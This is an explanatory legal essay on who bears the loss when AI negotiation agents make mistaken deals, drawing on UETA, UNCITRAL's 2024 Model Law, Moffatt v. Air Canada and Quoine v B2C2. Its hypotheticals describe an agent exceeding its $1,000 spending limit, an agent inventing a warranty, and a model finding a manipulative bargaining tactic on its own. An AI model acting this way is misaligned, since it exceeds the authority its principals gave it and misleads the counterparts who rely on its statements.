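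Software outside the model must be able to stop the agents quickly by blocking all new offers and acceptances, and by withdrawing open offers where it can. The company then goes back to the last version that worked. It needs to have saved the model version, prompt, limits and surrounding software as a set, since an old prompt may behave differently with a new model. If the provider has retired the old model, people have to take over the negotiations. The company should add the failed conversations to its replay collection before it uses the agents again.

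## Whether a mistaken deal stands

Stopping an agent does not cancel the deals it has already closed. The company has to catch every error before the agent accepts a deal, unless it can undo the deal, in which case it has some time afterwards. The law allows a company to escape some mistaken deals, mainly when the other side should have noticed that something was wrong.

### Why the agent's acceptance counts as the company's

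An AI agent can't own property or be sued, so when it agrees to a price, a court has to decide which person or company made the agreement. In the United States, the starting point is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York has its own law on electronic records and signatures.

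UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review, which is broad enough to cover a negotiation agent. The Commissioners' comments call such a program a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. So an order that a company's computer sends automatically is the company's order, just as if an employee had typed it.

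A contract also requires an intention to make one, which the Commissioners say comes from programming and using the machine. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

The result is much the same with a human buyer. If an employer led the seller to believe that an employee could close deals, the employee's deal usually binds the employer even if it exceeds a private limit of $1,000. Lawyers call this apparent authority.

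In 1999 the Commissioners assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that learn, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. They also left the ordinary law of mistake in place, so a company may still be able to escape a contract its agent formed.

### When an American buyer can undo a transaction

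Suppose a man orders a machine through a seller's agent and types 11 instead of 1. The agent confirms the order at once. Under UETA, an individual can undo such an error if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. He must promptly tell the seller that he made an error and did not intend to order 11 machines. He must also follow reasonable instructions for returning them and must not have used or benefited from them.

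The seller can't remove this right by contract. It can avoid the problem by having its software show the complete order and ask for confirmation, because the buyer then has a chance to correct the error. The Arizona State Legislature's *Effect of change or error* follows the uniform text closely, but each state can change the wording when it adopts the Act.

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the right more broadly, as a way for individuals to get out of purchases when a shopping agent gave them no chance to correct errors. The Act itself covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with someone else's agent. If a shopper's own agent misreads a price, the Commissioners class this as a system error, and the shopper has to rely on other rules.

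One of those rules also helps companies. It applies when both sides have agreed on a procedure for detecting transmission errors, such as an order for 100 units that arrives as an order for 1,000. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can avoid the effect of any error the other would have caught by following it too.

In all other cases, the general law of mistake applies. The Commissioners refer to the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Under the Restatement, a party that alone made a mistake can escape the contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake and the mistaken party does not bear the risk of it. A company that used its agent knowing it fails once in 500 negotiations may struggle to show that it didn't accept that risk.

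### A United Nations rule for unexpected actions

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, as language models do. A model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing the system's action to a person. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, and an unexpected result alone does not change this. UNCITRAL (2025), in the guide it published with the text, advises courts to consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that rents its agent from a software supplier would therefore probably have to answer to the counterpart, though it could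 still bring a claim against the supplier.

Article 8 allows an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the counterpart may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action
- the counterpart knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it

The delegates who drafted the Model Law had in mind outcomes that a party would have refused, or would have accepted only on fundamentally different terms. The first condition depends on what the company could reasonably have expected in the circumstances, not on what it privately expected. Test records could therefore count against a company if they show that it had already seen its agent make the same mistake.

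Article 8 is optional because some of those involved thought a special rule was unnecessary and feared that it would interfere with national contract law. A country can enact the rest without that article.

UNCITRAL's guide doesn't list any country that has enacted the Model Law. In May 2026, UNCITRAL (2026) included the Model Law in a review of its texts on electronic commerce. More than a hundred jurisdictions have adopted the older texts, according to CIT, but they may not have adopted this one. A company trading abroad has to check whether the law that governs its contract includes the Model Law and, if so, article 8.

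### A refund the airline did not offer

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's site that said the airline did not accept applications after travel.

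Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and a return ticket for C$845.38, and applied for a refund within the week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to pay.

The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

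Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the false statement and lost money as a result. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the two tickets add up to $1,640.36 and Rivers used $1,630.36 as their total.

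The decision is narrow. Rivers awarded Moffatt compensation for relying on a careless statement, so a company that had taken reasonable care might have a defence. He did not hold that the chatbot's promise became a term of the contract. Air Canada claimed that its conditions of carriage protected it, but it never produced the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide whether such a clause would work. The airline also gave no information about the kind of chatbot it used, so the case does not establish that a language model produced the error. In the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

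### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Moffatt was a person who believed a machine, whereas *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in the Singapore Court of Appeal, concerned a deal that two programs made with nobody watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it. B2C2, a trading company, used its own software to place orders there. The software needed a price to work from even when there were no other orders, so Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of it, set it to offer one ether for sale at 10 bitcoin in that case. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

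On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed Quoine's own orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and the exchange ran short of orders. Six days later, Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as customers who might not be able to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

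Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no express or implied contract term that entitled Quoine to cancel these trades.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, this defence requires that the mistake was about a fundamental term of the contract and that the other party actually knew of it. Equity, a separate branch of law, has a more flexible version of the defence, which can apply if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

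But neither customer had chosen the price, and B2C2 did not know the trades were happening. The majority therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

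One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have let Quoine cancel the trades, because both sides recognised the mistake as soon as they saw them and Quoine could easily put it right before anyone else had a legal interest in them. Any human trader who saw the trades would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Boonen's own email the next morning had the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

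The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, so a court should not add one afterwards. B2C2 won its contract claim but lost a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust. The court left damages to a later stage and did not decide whether the more flexible version of the defence can cover mistakes about something other than a term.

### When nobody chose the number

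The majority could question Boonen's motives because he had typed the number 10 into his program. They stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic. An AI agent that negotiates from a prompt is not deterministic, and nobody types in the price it accepts. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count when no person takes part in forming the contract.

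*Quoine* gives a partial answer, because the majority also counted what the person running a program learns before the contract is formed. Suppose a seller's staff notice that one buyer's agent overpays by $1,000 whenever someone mentions a rival bidder, and they instruct their own agent to mention one every time. A court could find that the seller knew of the mistake and exploited it, although no employee saw the particular deal. If the seller's model discovered this tactic by itself and nobody noticed, a court applying the majority's test might find that the seller did not know of the mistake.

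UNCITRAL's delegates considered a rule for deciding whether a mistaken deal stands. One proposal was to infer a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was used. The delegates left the question to judges.

### The $1,050 deal and the invented warranty

The buyer whose agent agreed to pay $1,050 for the used machine, over the agent's $1,000 limit, will almost certainly have to pay. The agent's acceptance counts as the buyer's. The seller could not see the limit, and $1,050 is an ordinary price for such a machine, so the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. The buyer's claim would therefore fail under both the law of mistake and article 8.

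If the agent had confused dollars with cents and accepted a price of $100,000 for a machine worth about $1,000, the buyer would have a good case for undoing the deal, because the seller should have realised that no buyer would knowingly pay that much. If the buyer of the $1 car had sued the dealer, he would have faced the same difficulty as this seller, since he could hardly claim to have thought the price was serious.

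The agent's wording can also change the result. If it had told the seller, "My limit is $1,000, but I accept $1,050", the seller would have had reason to ask whether the buyer really agreed. The buyer could rely on that message only if it had kept the log.

The invented warranty, which left the buyer with a machine worth $100 less than the price, could end in three ways.

| What a court decides | Buyer | Seller |
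|---|---|---|
| The promise has no legal effect | −$100 | +$150 |
| The seller pays damages for a careless false statement | $0 | +$50 |
| The warranty is part of the contract | +$50 | −$30 |

The middle row follows the reasoning in *Moffatt*, which puts the buyer back where it would have been without the false statement. The outcome in the last row is more likely if the agent included the warranty as a term of the offer. A two-year warranty is common, so the seller would find it hard to argue that the buyer should have known it was an error. That argument would be easier to make if the agent had offered a right to refunds for a hundred years.

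The second row is less certain if the buyer also used an agent. Moffatt read the chatbot's answer and then decided to fly, but it may be that nobody at the buying company read about the warranty. *Moffatt* does not settle whether a company can rely on a statement that only its software processed.

### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can agree in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes. Providers of shopping agents use disclaimers that leave responsibility with the user and the merchant, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An American court could find a disclaimer that puts all the risk on the user unconscionable and refuse to enforce it. Such a disclaimer also cannot remove an individual's right under UETA to undo an error.

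Retailers have a harder problem, because a shopper who buys through an agent may never see the retailer's terms. National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* (2026) lists the enforceability of these terms among the open legal questions and advises retailers to update them for agents. It also reports that a large online retailer obtained a preliminary injunction against agents that transact on its site. The shoppers had given their agents permission, but the retailer had not authorised the agents to enter password-protected accounts. This ruling on access doesn't settle who pays when an agent with permission buys the wrong thing.

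In the same article, lawyers at Sheppard Mullin mention a US government initiative on standards for secure and compatible agents. Such standards may help a retailer verify what an agent is allowed to buy, but they don't determine who bears the loss from a bad purchase.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard clauses for deals between companies, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. Their *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* was still a working draft in May 2026, and the European Law Institute had not approved it.

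Two companies that trade often could write their own clause now, such as one that lets either side cancel within 24 hours if the price is more than 25 percent above or below the average of their last ten deals. With an average of $900, the clause would cover any price above $1,125, so it would let the buyer cancel the $100,000 purchase but not the one at $1,050. To get out of the $1,050 purchase, the buyer would need a clause that makes every acceptance provisional until its own software confirms it. Either clause would be safer in the main agreement, since the risk statement on Quoine's website did not protect the company in *Quoine*.

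### Who should bear the loss

The main argument for holding a company to its agent's words is that the company controls the risk. It chooses the model, writes the prompt and can install a commitment check, while the counterpart sees only the messages. The company also keeps the profit when the agent does well. If it could disown the agent's mistakes, it could use them as an excuse to leave any deal it regretted. Suppose an agent bought a machine for $900, and a week later similar machines were selling for $700. The buyer could blame the agent, cancel the deal and save $200 by buying elsewhere.

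That argument is much weaker when the counterpart must have seen the error. A seller who has to give up a $100,000 payment for a used machine loses only a windfall. Enforcing such deals would also reward suppliers who hunt for faulty agents.

Granting relief will also lead to disputes over what the other side should have noticed. A price 20 percent above average might be a mistake, or the buyer might have accepted it because it needs the machine by Friday. The exception therefore has to be narrow, and both the American law of mistake and article 8 limit it according to what the counterpart knew or should have known.

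With that limit, the two positions are compatible when a person reads the offer. They conflict over deals between two machines, the issue on which the judges in *Quoine* split. For language models, Mance's approach seems more practical, because a court can ask what a reasonable person would have thought on seeing the deal, even if nobody programmed the price. The majority's concern for certainty matters more on an exchange, where one trade quickly leads to others, than in the sale of a single machine.

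### How soon the company has to act

A company has the most control before its agent accepts. A commitment check at that stage can stop a mistaken deal without any legal argument. Under American law, the company can also usually withdraw its agent's offer until the other side accepts it.

After acceptance, the company can get out of the deal only if the seller agrees or the law gives it a right to cancel. It should tell the seller about the error at once and refuse the goods if they arrive. An individual who wants to use UETA's right to undo an error has to do both promptly, and loses the right by using the goods. A payment mandate can block the payment, but this does not cancel the debt.

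Software can leave very little time to catch a mistake before the other side acts on the deal. Before Quoine reversed the 13 trades the next day, B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. A machine seller moves more slowly but may still ship within a day or two, so a company that reviews its agent's deals once a week would often find the error after delivery.
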